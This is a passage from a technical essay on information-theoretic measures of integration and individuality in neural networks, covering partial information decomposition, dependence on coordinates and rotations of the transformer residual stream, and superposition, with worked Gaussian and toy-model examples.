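Σ(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) = Σ(Xₜ₊₁) − Σ(Xₜ₊₁,Xₜ) Σ(Xₜ)⁻¹ Σ(Xₜ,Xₜ₊₁).

Its determinant, written det, shrinks as prediction improves. In bits:

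- I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁) = ½ log₂ [ det Σ(Xₜ₊₁) / det Σ(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) ]
- total correlation = ½ log₂ [ det Σ(U) · det Σ(V) / det Σ(X) ]
- stochastic interaction = ½ log₂ [ det Σ(Uₜ₊₁|Uₜ) · det Σ(Vₜ₊₁|Vₜ) / det Σ(Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) ]

Whole-minus-sum equals stochastic interaction minus total correlation. The correction uses the first formula with individual parts in place of X. If U and V are exact copies of one continuous variable, det Σ(X) is zero and the total correlation is infinite, so the duplicated-bit example has no direct continuous version.

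We can get close to it with a two-unit model from the 2018 comparison. At each step both units take the value 0.4U + 0.4V plus noise of variance 1, and c is the correlation between the two noise terms. As c approaches 1, the units become copies of each other. The formulas give these values in bits:

| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Total correlation | 0.18 | 1.89 |
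| Whole-minus-sum | 0.12 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Corrected | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The connections between the units are the same in both columns, but stochastic interaction quadruples while the corrected measure of integration falls almost to zero.

### Six measures on the same networks

Mediano and colleagues carried out the 2018 comparison to find out how far such disagreements go. They included whole-minus-sum, stochastic interaction and four other measures:

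- Integrated synergy is the information about the joint future that the parts provide only together.
- Decoder-based integrated information is the loss in recovering the past state with a decoder that ignores the links between the parts.
- Geometric integrated information is the distance to the closest model in which no influence passes between the parts, although their noise may still be correlated.
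- Causal density is the average information that one part adds to a prediction of another, beyond what all the other variables provide.

Mediano and colleagues tested the measures on linear networks with Gaussian noise and either two or eight nodes. They considered only cuts into equal halves so that the choice of cut would not affect the comparison. They wanted a measure to rise with connection strength and fall with noise correlation, since they were looking for systems that act as one while their parts remain distinct.

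On the two-node network, integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density did this. Stochastic interaction grew without limit as the noise correlation approached 1, whole-minus-sum became negative, and the geometric measure didn't change with noise correlation. The results were partly different on an eight-node network that earlier researchers had optimised for high whole-minus-sum, where integrated synergy rose slightly with noise correlation and whole-minus-sum no longer became negative.

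Mediano and colleagues then compared six eight-node networks with different wiring. All six measures ranked the fully connected network last. Four ranked a simple one-way ring first, and the other two ranked it second. The small-world index, a standard index of complex wiring, gave a very different order and ranked the one-way ring last, which makes the measures' agreement less reassuring. The index's rank correlation with three of the measures was about −0.4. The measures' rankings also depended on overall connection strength. With weaker connections, the two networks optimised for whole-minus-sum scored highest.

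Mediano and colleagues think a measure of complexity should peak at intermediate levels of correlation between nodes, and four measures did so on random networks. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with correlation, while whole-minus-sum mostly fell. Mediano and colleagues call whole-minus-sum erratic and recommend further work on integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density. Their recommendation rests on their view of what integration should mean and on results from small linear systems. Still, the comparison shows that a score for a trained network means little unless we know which measure produced it.

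### Redundancy has no agreed definition

Both the corrected measure and integrated synergy depend on a definition of redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches since 2010. Researchers have proposed many properties that a good definition should have, and some of these are provably incompatible.

A small example shows why the disagreement persists. The sources are two independent fair bits, and the target is the pair. The original 2010 definition assigns the sources 1 bit of redundancy, which seems absurd because they are independent. But if we relabel the target's four values A, B, C and D, it no longer has visible components, and a definition that depends only on the statistics must assign both versions the same redundancy. This problem directly affects measures of integration, because their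 target is the joint future of the parts.

With two sources, choosing a value for redundancy also determines synergy, because ordinary mutual information fixes redundancy minus synergy. (NTIC, from the theory of individuality, is this difference when the target is the candidate's next state.) *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) uses this difference to bound both quantities. If no piece may be negative, redundancy must be at least this difference and at least zero, and at most the information the weaker source gives about the target. Minimum-mutual-information redundancy is the upper bound. For an AND gate with two random inputs, redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits, and synergy anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits. Reporting the range avoids having to choose a definition.

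The upper end is a risky choice when the parts have many dimensions, because it compares amounts of information and ignores what the information is about. Suppose U holds two random bits, a and b, and V holds two more, c and d. At the next step U holds a and c, and V holds b and d. Two bits have crossed between the parts, and whole-minus-sum is correctly 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 bits. But each part's present gives exactly 1 bit about each part's future, so the minimum is 1 bit and the corrected measure is 3 bits, even though the parts never share a bit.

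### Defining the pieces for continuous variables

Many definitions of redundancy were made for finite lists of outcomes, and researchers have extended them to real values in several ways.

In *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables*, Schick-Poland, Makkeh and colleagues (2021) build on a definition of redundant information called shared exclusions. If the sources take the values s₁ and s₂, the redundant information about a target value t is log₂ [ p(t | the first source is s₁ or the second is s₂) / p(t) ]. For continuous sources, the conditioning event has probability zero, so they use measure theory to construct the conditional probability. The decomposition covers any number of sources and any mixture of discrete and continuous variables, which would suit world models whose latent states contain both. Some of its terms can be negative, which they interpret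 as misinformation.

Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*, defines one source as less informative than another if we could simulate the first by processing the second and adding noise, without using the target. Redundancy is the most information about the target that a variable can carry while being less informative than every source. Union information is the least that a variable can carry while being more informative than every source, and synergy is the information the sources jointly provide beyond the union information. The usual equations relating these quantities need not hold under these definitions.

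For Gaussian variables, Kolchinsky proves that this comparison reduces to comparing matrices. One source is less informative than another if observing it leaves at least as much variance in every direction of the target. In a continuous version of the two-bit example, each source is a noisy view of a different, independent component of the target. Minimum-mutual-information redundancy is 0.35 nats here, whereas Kolchinsky's definition gives 0. Union information and synergy have closed formulas for two sources, and the algorithm for the general case runs on systems with up to 1,000 dimensions.

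Kolchinsky applies the method to a simulated controller that keeps a drifting particle in place by combining a sensor reading with a memory of earlier readings. When the sensor is accurate, all the memory's information about the control force is redundant. As the sensor becomes noisier, synergy rises to 0.31 nats, or 39% of the total. When the sensor is very noisy, its information becomes redundant instead. A world model's memory and current observation are related in a similar way, so this kind of analysis could be useful there. However, it would not provide the redundancy function that ΦID needs, which must handle several targets as well as several sources.

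*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives determinant formulas that work with many sources. The method replaces each source with a copy that has the same relation to the target, and the copies are related to one another only through the target. For two sources, redundancy is the mutual information between the copies. This is fast to compute, but it can underestimate redundancy and make synergy negative. Van Santen and colleagues consider two identical sources and a target that is a noisy copy of them. All the information each source carries about the target is then redundant, 0.53 bits in their example, but the definition gives a redundancy of 0.32 bits and therefore a synergy of −0.21 bits.

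### What synergy means in a Gaussian system

Much of the disagreement between definitions disappears when the target is a single number and all variables are jointly Gaussian. Van Santen and colleagues confirm an earlier result that several leading definitions then reduce to minimum mutual information. This result doesn't extend to targets with several dimensions, such as the joint future of a latent state.

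Van Santen and colleagues also show that all synergy in a Gaussian system of two sources and one target comes from pairwise relations. A Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its means and pairwise covariances, so nothing like an exclusive-or is possible. Statisticians call this synergy suppression, meaning that knowing one source strengthens the association between the other source and the target. For example, if X₁ is the target plus independent noise and X₂ is that same noise, X₂ alone doesn't help predict the target, but subtracting it from X₁ recovers the target exactly.

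Synergy of this kind is common. When Van Santen and colleagues drew correlation matrices at random, 62% had more synergy than redundancy. Even independent sources produce synergy. If two independent sources correlate with the target at 0.6 and 0.4, they provide 0.32 and 0.13 bits separately and 0.53 bits together. The excess of 0.08 bits arises because each source explains some of the variation that obscures the other. Any noisy weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs behaves this way, and a unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum before applying its nonlinearity. Positive Gaussian synergy in activations may therefore result only from this summation.

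The same formulas can completely miss stronger interactions. For example, two activations could be independent Gaussians, and a third could have a random size but be positive exactly when the first two have the same sign. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero and the determinant formulas give zero for the information between them. But the first two together determine the sign of the third, which is 1 bit of pure synergy.

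## How the choice of coordinates changes the answer

Every measure so far depends on a list of parts, but we can rotate the axes of an activation space to any angle and describe the same vector with different numbers. Rotation loses no information, but it can change an integration score from zero to a large value.

### What survives a change of coordinates

The mutual information I(U;V) between two groups of variables stays the same when we replace U with g(U) and V with k(V), where g and k are smooth and invertible. The simplest example is switching from metres to millimetres. The differential entropy of U rises by the average of log |det J|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g and |det J| is the factor by which g stretches volumes. The entropy of V rises by the corresponding amount for k, and the joint entropy rises by the sum of the two, so these terms cancel in I(U;V) = H(U) + H(V)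 − H(U,V).

The cancellation fails when the new variables mix the groups. Suppose U and V are independent Gaussians with variances 4 and 1, so their mutual information is 0. Rotating the axes by 45° gives two new variables with a correlation of 0.6 and a mutual information of 0.22 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The individuality measures A*, A, nC and NTIC are sums and differences of such terms, and so are total correlation, whole-minus-sum, stochastic interaction and the corrected measure. Their values stay the same under invertible coordinate changes within the candidate and within its environment, or within each part, but generally change when variables are mixed across the boundary. The same is true of the density version of specific local integration. Only I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁), the information that the whole state carries about its future, stays the same under every invertible coordinate change,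 because it treats the whole state as a single group.

A* and nC are slightly more robust than the other measures. They depend on which variables make up the candidate S, but not on how we describe the environment. We can even add the candidate's variables to the environment's, as long as the full state remains recoverable, because nC is I(Sₜ,Eₜ;Sₜ₊₁) minus A*, and neither term changes. Colonial individuality, A, can change when we redescribe the environment in this way.

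Fewer coordinate changes preserve the minimum over all cuts than preserve the value for a single cut. Rotating the variables within one group doesn't affect a cut that keeps the group whole, but it can change the value for a cut that splits the group. The minimum is therefore only guaranteed to stay the same when we change each variable separately, such as by rescaling it, or reorder the variables. The same is true of complete local integration. The Gaussian formulas depend on the coordinates in another way, because they use only covariances. Applying tanh to every coordinate doesn't change the true mutual information, but it does change the value that the formulas give.

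### One system, two sets of axes

Suppose x is a variable with memory and y is pure noise. At each step, x becomes 0.9 times its old value plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.19, and y takes a fresh Gaussian value. The two never interact, and both have mean 0 and variance 1.

Two Gaussian variables with correlation r have a mutual information of −½ ln(1 − r²) nats. Successive values of x have a correlation of 0.9, so x has −½ ln 0.19 = 0.830 nats of mutual information with its next value, while y has none with its own. The pair also has 0.830 nats with its next value. With x and y as the parts, whole-minus-sum is 0.830 − 0.830 − 0 = 0. As a candidate, x has A* = 0.830, and nC = 0 because y does not help predict it.

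Now rotate the axes by 45°:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2.

The covariance between successive values of u is half of 0.9 plus half of 0, which is 0.45, and the same is true of v. Each has −½ ln(1 − 0.45²) = 0.113 nats of mutual information with its own next value, so whole-minus-sum is 0.830 − 0.113 − 0.113 = 0.604 nats.

To find nC for the candidate u, we need to know how well u and v together predict the next u. Together they determine x, which has a correlation of 0.9/√2 = 0.636 with the next u, and y, which doesn't help predict it. They therefore provide −½ ln(1 − 0.405) = 0.260 nats of information about the next u. Subtracting A* leaves nC = 0.260 − 0.113 = 0.147 nats.

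| Quantity, in nats | Parts x and y | Parts u and v |
|---|---|---|
| I(Xₜ;Xₜ₊₁) | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-minus-sum | 0 | 0.604 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0 | 0.604 |
| Corrected measure | 0 | 0.717 |
| A* of x or u | 0.830 | 0.113 |
| A of x or u | 0.830 | 0.147 |
| nC of x or u | 0 | 0.147 |

Depending on the coordinates, the same system is either a closed individual next to some irrelevant noise or two parts that constantly influence each other. The scores change gradually with the angle of rotation. A rotation of 10° gives a whole-minus-sum of 0.11 nats, and 45° gives the maximum.

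The example also shows how A and nC differ. If we keep x as the candidate but describe the environment by x + y, A* and nC stay at 0.830 and 0, while A falls from 0.830 to 0.571.

Total correlation is zero in both columns because two independent Gaussians with equal variance remain independent when the axes are rotated. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains, two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable they share is Gaussian. If x and y were not Gaussian, their joint distribution at a single moment would distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones, but here only their behaviour over time does.

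### Making any variables independent

Nonlinear changes of coordinates give even more freedom. Darmois showed in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in more general form in 1999, that any smooth distribution has a change of coordinates that makes its variables independent. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that this result requires the probability density to be positive everywhere.

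The construction replaces x₁ with its rank, the fraction of its distribution that lies below its present value. It then replaces x₂ with its rank among the values x₂ takes when x₁ has its present value. This second rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. A third variable is replaced with its rank given the first two, and so on. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the procedure as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the standard method for turning a set of vectors into perpendicular ones.

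For two Gaussian variables x₁ and x₂ with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the new variables are Φ(x₁) and Φ((x₂ − 0.9x₁)/0.436), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The total correlation falls from 0.830 nats to 0.

Constructing independent variables doesn't mean we have found the variables that generated the data. Gresele and colleagues point out in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that the construction's outputs are independent even if the original sources were not. The outputs also aren't unique. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that we could replace x₁ with almost any function of x₁ and x₂, run the same construction, and get a different set of independent variables.

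A total correlation measured at one moment therefore depends heavily on the coordinates. But the construction uses only the distribution at that moment, so in general it does not remove dependence across time. For example, u and v are independent at every moment, yet whole-minus-sum is 0.604 nats because each helps to predict the other's next value.

Some systems stay integrated in every linear coordinate system. Suppose that at each step u takes the value 0.9v plus noise, v takes the value −0.9u plus noise, and u and v both have variance 1. Neither variable predicts its own next value, but together they provide 1.66 nats of information about their next values. Any weighted sum au + bv also fails to predict its own next value, because its covariance with that value is 0.9ab − 0.9ab = 0. Whole-minus-sum is therefore 1.66 nats whichever linear axes we choose.

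Time can also help to find the right axes when a system does consist of separate processes. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Morioka showed in 2017 that, under certain assumptions, dependence on the previous time point can make the independent sources recoverable. The order of the sources and a separate transformation of each remain undetermined, but neither affects the measures.

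### Why a transformer's residual stream can be rotated

This freedom would matter less if networks came with natural axes. Whether they do depends on where we look.

Most large language models and many recent world models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, which may be a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The vector that accumulates these updates is called the residual stream.

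Suppose we replace every vector x in the stream with Rx, where R is a rotation. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix W. If we also replace W with WRᵀ, the layer computes WRᵀRx = Wx, as before, because a rotation's transpose undoes it. We then multiply the layer's output matrix by R, so the layer adds R times its old output to Rx. The sum is R times the old sum, and the next layer can read it in the same way. Many transformers also divide each vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it (RMSNorm). Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the divisor stays the same.

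Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, give the exact conditions. The network must use RMSNorm, or the older LayerNorm with its weights merged into the neighbouring matrices, and every layer must use the same R. They tested this on a small transformer with about a million random weights and measured the largest change in its next-token predictions. A shared rotation caused essentially no change with RMSNorm and a very small one with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own rotation caused a much larger change.

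Inside a layer, we lose most of the freedom to choose coordinates, because a standard layer applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to each hidden unit separately. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This differs from (1, 0), so the result depends on the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that applying one fixed function to every entry commutes with all rotations only if the function is linear. We can still reorder the hidden units without changing the network's output, provided we reorder the neighbouring weights to match.

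Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are an intermediate case. A head computes a score for how strongly one token attends to another by comparing two vectors, a query and a key. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so we can apply the same rotation to both inside the head without changing the scores.

The same reasoning applies to world models. PlaNet and Dreamer compute their memory with a gated recurrent unit, which gives the memory natural axes because it multiplies each coordinate by its own gate at every step. But if one linear layer writes a latent vector and other linear layers read it, we can rotate that vector, like a residual stream, without changing what the network computes, as long as we adjust those layers' weights to match.

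### What training does with this freedom

Training can make some axes special even when the network's design treats all axes alike. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions sometimes took extremely large values. If features pointed in random directions, the numbers in an activation would look like samples from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

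To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike, but the large values remained. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in its calculations weren't the cause either. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original, which suggests that transformers don't need the special axes. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the usual algorithm for training transformers, but said they hadn't proved it.

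Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if we rotate the weights, training rotates with them. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the result depends on the axes. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. The pairs trained with gradient descent remained equivalent up to rounding error, while those trained with Adam separated at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%.

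Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam produces the large coordinates, using a model with 12 million parameters. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above a normal distribution's value under Adam but stayed close to that value under gradient descent with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that Adam is the cause, at least in small models.

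Most of the stream may nevertheless have no preferred axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. For each pair, McCann fitted the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. By a standard measure of distance, the fitted rotations were 31.99 from no rotation, compared with 32.00 for random rotations in 512 dimensions. This distance alone is weak evidence, because reshuffling all the axes would also give 32. However, the fitted rotations were hardly any closer to the best-fitting reshuffling than to no rotation, and their eigenvalues were distributed as expected for random rotations.

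The rotation doesn't account for all the differences between models. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. After rotation, an autoencoder from one model reconstructed another model's activations well, but the strengths of individual features correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average between the models. McCann also reports that separately learned directions matched closely without rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9 in most layers. Under truly random rotations, the best chance matches would be below 0.2, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

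*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides some independent support. It compares two 125-million-parameter transformers trained from different seeds, after aligning the directions from which they read their final predictions. These read-out directions agreed fairly well, but the frames in which the two models represented intermediate concepts were 89.7° apart on average, about the same as for unrelated frames. The task seems to fix the output directions but not the others. Adam's large coordinates are compatible with this if they involve only a small share of the features.

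If the axes are close to random, consistent scores across training runs are weak evidence of integration. Suppose a latent state has 1,000 dimensions, where one direction behaves like x above and the other 999 are noise like y, and each training run rotates the whole state at random. If we cut the coordinates into two halves, x is split almost equally between them, and whole-minus-sum is about 0.60 nats for nearly every rotation. The runs would give similar scores that indicate substantial integration, even though the system separates into independent parts in better coordinates.

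Outside the residual stream, the axes are more meaningful. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and rotated the values entering the nonlinearity of one layer after another. Each time, they froze the rotated layers and retrained the rest. The later layers could not compensate, and the damage was similar to that from replacing the frozen layers with random ones.

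The axes can matter without being the same in every network. Brown and colleagues matched the units of separately trained networks using the best possible reordering. The match hardly improved in wider networks, and for most widths it was worse than between two untrained networks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a seemingly opposite result in *Contravariance Theory*. If two networks with ReLU layers agree up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer must correspond to a single unit in the other network, up to scale.

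The two results are compatible. Yamins and Nayebi guarantee a match for only a fraction of a layer's units, equal to the number of units the task requires divided by the layer's width. This fraction can be small in a wide network. Their theorem also assumes the linear agreement, which real networks reach only approximately.

### Living with the dependence

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, accept that the answer depends on the coordinates and call this "not a bug, but rather a feature". Their theory of emergence is about how a whole relates to its parts, so they expect a change of parts to change the result. In their example, two fair coin tosses provide 1 bit of synergy about their exclusive-or. If we describe the same pair by the exclusive-or and the first toss, that bit is unique to the exclusive-or.

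A measure that depends on the choice of parts is reasonable when the parts have an independent justification, as brain regions do, because the claim is then about those parts. It is less satisfactory for a latent vector whose axes depend on the training seed. The question of whether a world model contains an agent is not about any particular set of parts, so a result that holds for only one set of axes does not answer it.

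The architecture sometimes provides a natural choice of parts. Hidden units have meaningful axes, and results for larger groups depend even less on the choice of coordinates. If each token position is one part, rotating the residual stream does not change the result, because the rotation acts separately within each position. The same is true of a rotation inside an attention head if the whole head is one part. But these larger parts give lower resolution, since an object may occupy a fraction of one position or be spread over several. Smaller units such as neurons may not correspond to single things either. The learned directions of a sparse autoencoder could also serve as parts, but using them is also a choice of basis.

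Anyone training a new model can fix the axes beforehand. Oskin drew a random basis and penalized correlations between its coordinates during training. In seven of eight training runs, the models adopted the chosen axes with almost no loss of performance. Fixing the axes would make models easier to compare, but it wouldn't make those axes the right places to look for individuals.

We can also search for the coordinates that give the lowest integration score and report that score. For x and y above, the search finds the original axes and returns 0. For the pair that exchange values with a change of sign, it returns 1.66 nats if we allow only linear changes of coordinates. The result no longer depends on the initial axes, but the search is large because rotations in 1,000 dimensions have 499,500 independent angles.

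The search must also limit which coordinates are allowed. If any invertible recoding is allowed, one new variable can hold the first ten decimal places of every old variable, and another can hold the remaining digits. The first variable then carries nearly all the predictive information, and whole-minus-sum falls to about zero or below for almost any noisy system.

Freedom to choose directions also makes individuals too easy to find. Any linear system with more than two dimensions, driven by fresh noise at each step, has a set of one or two directions whose next values depend only on their own current values and the noise. This is because every real square matrix has an invariant subspace of that size. A search over directions will therefore always find a candidate with nC = 0, even in a system with random connections.

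Instead of searching for parts, we could search for a variable that describes the whole. Mediano and colleagues call a feature F of a system emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that no part can on its own. One practical test is whether

I(Fₜ;Fₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xᵢ,ₜ;Fₜ₊₁)

is positive, where the sum runs over the parts Xᵢ. A positive value establishes emergence without a definition of redundancy. With the cells of the Game of Life as parts, tests of this type confirmed that the type of moving pattern on the board is an emergent feature. Kaplanis and colleagues train a neural network to find features that meet an emergence criterion.

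Such a method could recover x from the rotated variables. With u and v as parts, x scores 0.830 − 0.260 − 0.260 = 0.31 nats on the test, so it is emergent. With x and y as parts, the score is 0.830 − 0.830 − 0 = 0. The search can therefore find a useful variable whose status as emergent depends on which variables the search started from. Like whole-minus-sum, the test subtracts redundant information more than once, so it can miss emergent features.

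The last option is to measure something cruder that doesn't depend on the coordinates. In *Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics*, Tajima and Kanai (2017) propose counting dimensions instead of bits. Their index is the number of dimensions of uncertainty about the previous state that remain when we observe each node separately, minus the number that remain when we observe all the nodes together. In a deterministic system of two nodes that influence each other, observing both narrows the previous state down to a few points, which have zero dimensions. Observing each separately leaves one dimension of uncertainty per node, so the index is 2. It is 1 if the influence runs in only one direction and 0 if the nodes are disconnected.

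The index is closely related to the dimension of the attractor, the set of states the system settles into. Smooth changes of coordinates do not alter this dimension. One variable may even be enough to find it, because in a deterministic system the recent history of one variable usually contains enough information to reconstruct the attractor's shape.

Tajima and Kanai acknowledge that dimension is a much coarser measure than information, that it is difficult to estimate from real data, and that their argument is rigorous only for deterministic systems. Their index also depends on which variables we choose as the parts. If we rotate two disconnected nonlinear nodes by 45°, each new variable generally depends on both old ones, and the index rises from 0 to 2. The attractor's dimension stays the same, but it can be 2 whether or not the nodes interact, so that dimension alone cannot establish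 integration. If a world model adds continuous noise to every coordinate of its latent state, the states fill all the available dimensions, and we learn nothing about the dynamics by counting them.

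## Superposition and why neurons are poor substitutes for cells

Rotating the axes can give every feature its own coordinate only if the features lie along perpendicular directions, and at most 1,000 features can do so in a 1,000-dimensional space. Networks can store more features than dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. A neuron (a hidden unit with its own nonlinearity) then responds to several features, so it is a poor substitute for a cell in a grid.

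### Why a network stores more features than it has dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of feature values, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

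When the network reads feature i, every other active feature j adds an unwanted amount, called interference, proportional to the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ. Interference is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Without the ReLU, storing extra features is never worth the interference, so the network keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, whether it stores extra features depends on their sparsity, meaning how often they are zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when all five were usually active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

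*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains why superposition works using the smallest possible case. Two independent features, each on with probability p, share the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are on and cancel out. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and ignoring the other has an error of p, so at p = 0.1 sharing reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.02. The best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

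The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) relates superposition to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose three independent features are each on with probability 0.1, and a network stores them in two neurons along unit directions 120° apart. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. The neurons' values are

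neuron 1 = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ and neuron 2 = 0.87(f₂ − f₃).

| Features that are on | Probability | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.081 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.081 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.009 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.009 | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU(Wᵀh) recovers any single active feature exactly. If two features are active, each comes out at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel and the output is the same as when none are. The network can therefore use the three features separately, with errors in only 2.8% of cases.

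The features are independent, but the neurons are not. Neuron 2 is nonzero exactly when one of features 2 and 3 is on without the other, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Neuron 1 is then −0.5 or 0.5, and otherwise it is −1, 0 or 1. So neuron 1 always reveals whether neuron 2 is zero, but never reveals its sign. The mutual information between the neurons is the entropy of an event with probability 0.18:

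−0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82 = 0.68 bits.

The neurons' correlation is nevertheless zero, because features 2 and 3 contribute equal and opposite covariances. The Gaussian formulas therefore give 0 bits. This is the right answer for the features, but the formulas give it only because the example is symmetric. If feature 2 were on 30% of the time, the features would still be independent, but the neurons would have a correlation of −0.27 and the Gaussian estimate would be 0.05 bits.

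The 0.68 bits are the total correlation at a single moment. The measures that involve time also depend on how the features change:

| Behaviour of the features (scores in bits) | Whole-minus-sum | Stochastic interaction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three take new random values at each step | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| None ever changes | −0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 never changes, the others take new values | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

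Every entry would be zero if the features were the parts. The corrected measure is right in the first two cases. In the third, both neurons carry information about feature 2, so the measure indicates integration where there is none.

### Why rotating the axes does not help

A rotation preserves the angles between feature directions, so overlapping directions still overlap. The counting argument that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes for neurons also applies to any set of axes. Every stored feature must affect at least one coordinate, so if no coordinate responds to more than one feature, there can't be more features than coordinates. Giving each feature its own part therefore requires more parts than dimensions, which sparse autoencoders provide.

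In the example, the two neurons have seven possible pairs of values. If two variables are independent, every combination of their values can occur, so the number of possible pairs is the number of values the first can take times the number the second can take. Seven is prime, so no change of coordinates can produce two independent coordinates unless one of them is constant.

Rotation can even make the result worse. The seven points are the corners and centre of a regular hexagon. If we rotate the axes by a multiple of 30°, the mutual information stays at 0.68 bits. At any other angle, no two points have the same value on either axis, so each coordinate determines the other, and the mutual information rises to 1.40 bits, the pair's entire entropy. The Gaussian estimate is zero at every angle because the correlation is always zero.

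Other arrangements have independent axes. For example, two neurons can store four features as two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. The neurons' values are then f₁ − f₂ and f₃ − f₄, which are independent if the four features are. Elhage and colleagues often found perpendicular groups like these in their trained models. Measuring the neurons would correctly show no integration, but each neuron would still contain two features.

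### Two entities in the same neurons

The same arrangement can hide the boundary between two entities. Suppose a world model observes two red lights and two blue lights. At each step, the left red light is on with probability 0.1, and the right red light repeats its state one step later. The blue lights behave the same way, independently of the red ones. Neuron 1 stores the left lights as red minus blue, and neuron 2 stores the right lights in the same way. Later layers can read red with a ReLU and blue with a ReLU of the negated value, so they can follow each colour separately except when both lights on the same side are on.

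With the four lights as parts, a cut between red and blue loses no predictive information, so there are two separate entities. With the neurons as parts, the only cut separates left from right and splits both entities. Neuron 2 always takes the value that neuron 1 had one step earlier, so whole-minus-sum equals the entropy of neuron 1, 0.86 bits, and the two independent signals look like one integrated system.

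Searching for individuals among the neurons doesn't find the signals either. Neither neuron predicts its own next value, so A* is zero for both. The flow into neuron 2 from its environment, nC, is 0.86 bits. The only other candidate is the pair, which contains both entities. Rotation cannot separate the entities, because the two red directions span the whole plane, and so do the two blue ones.

### Computing with shared neurons

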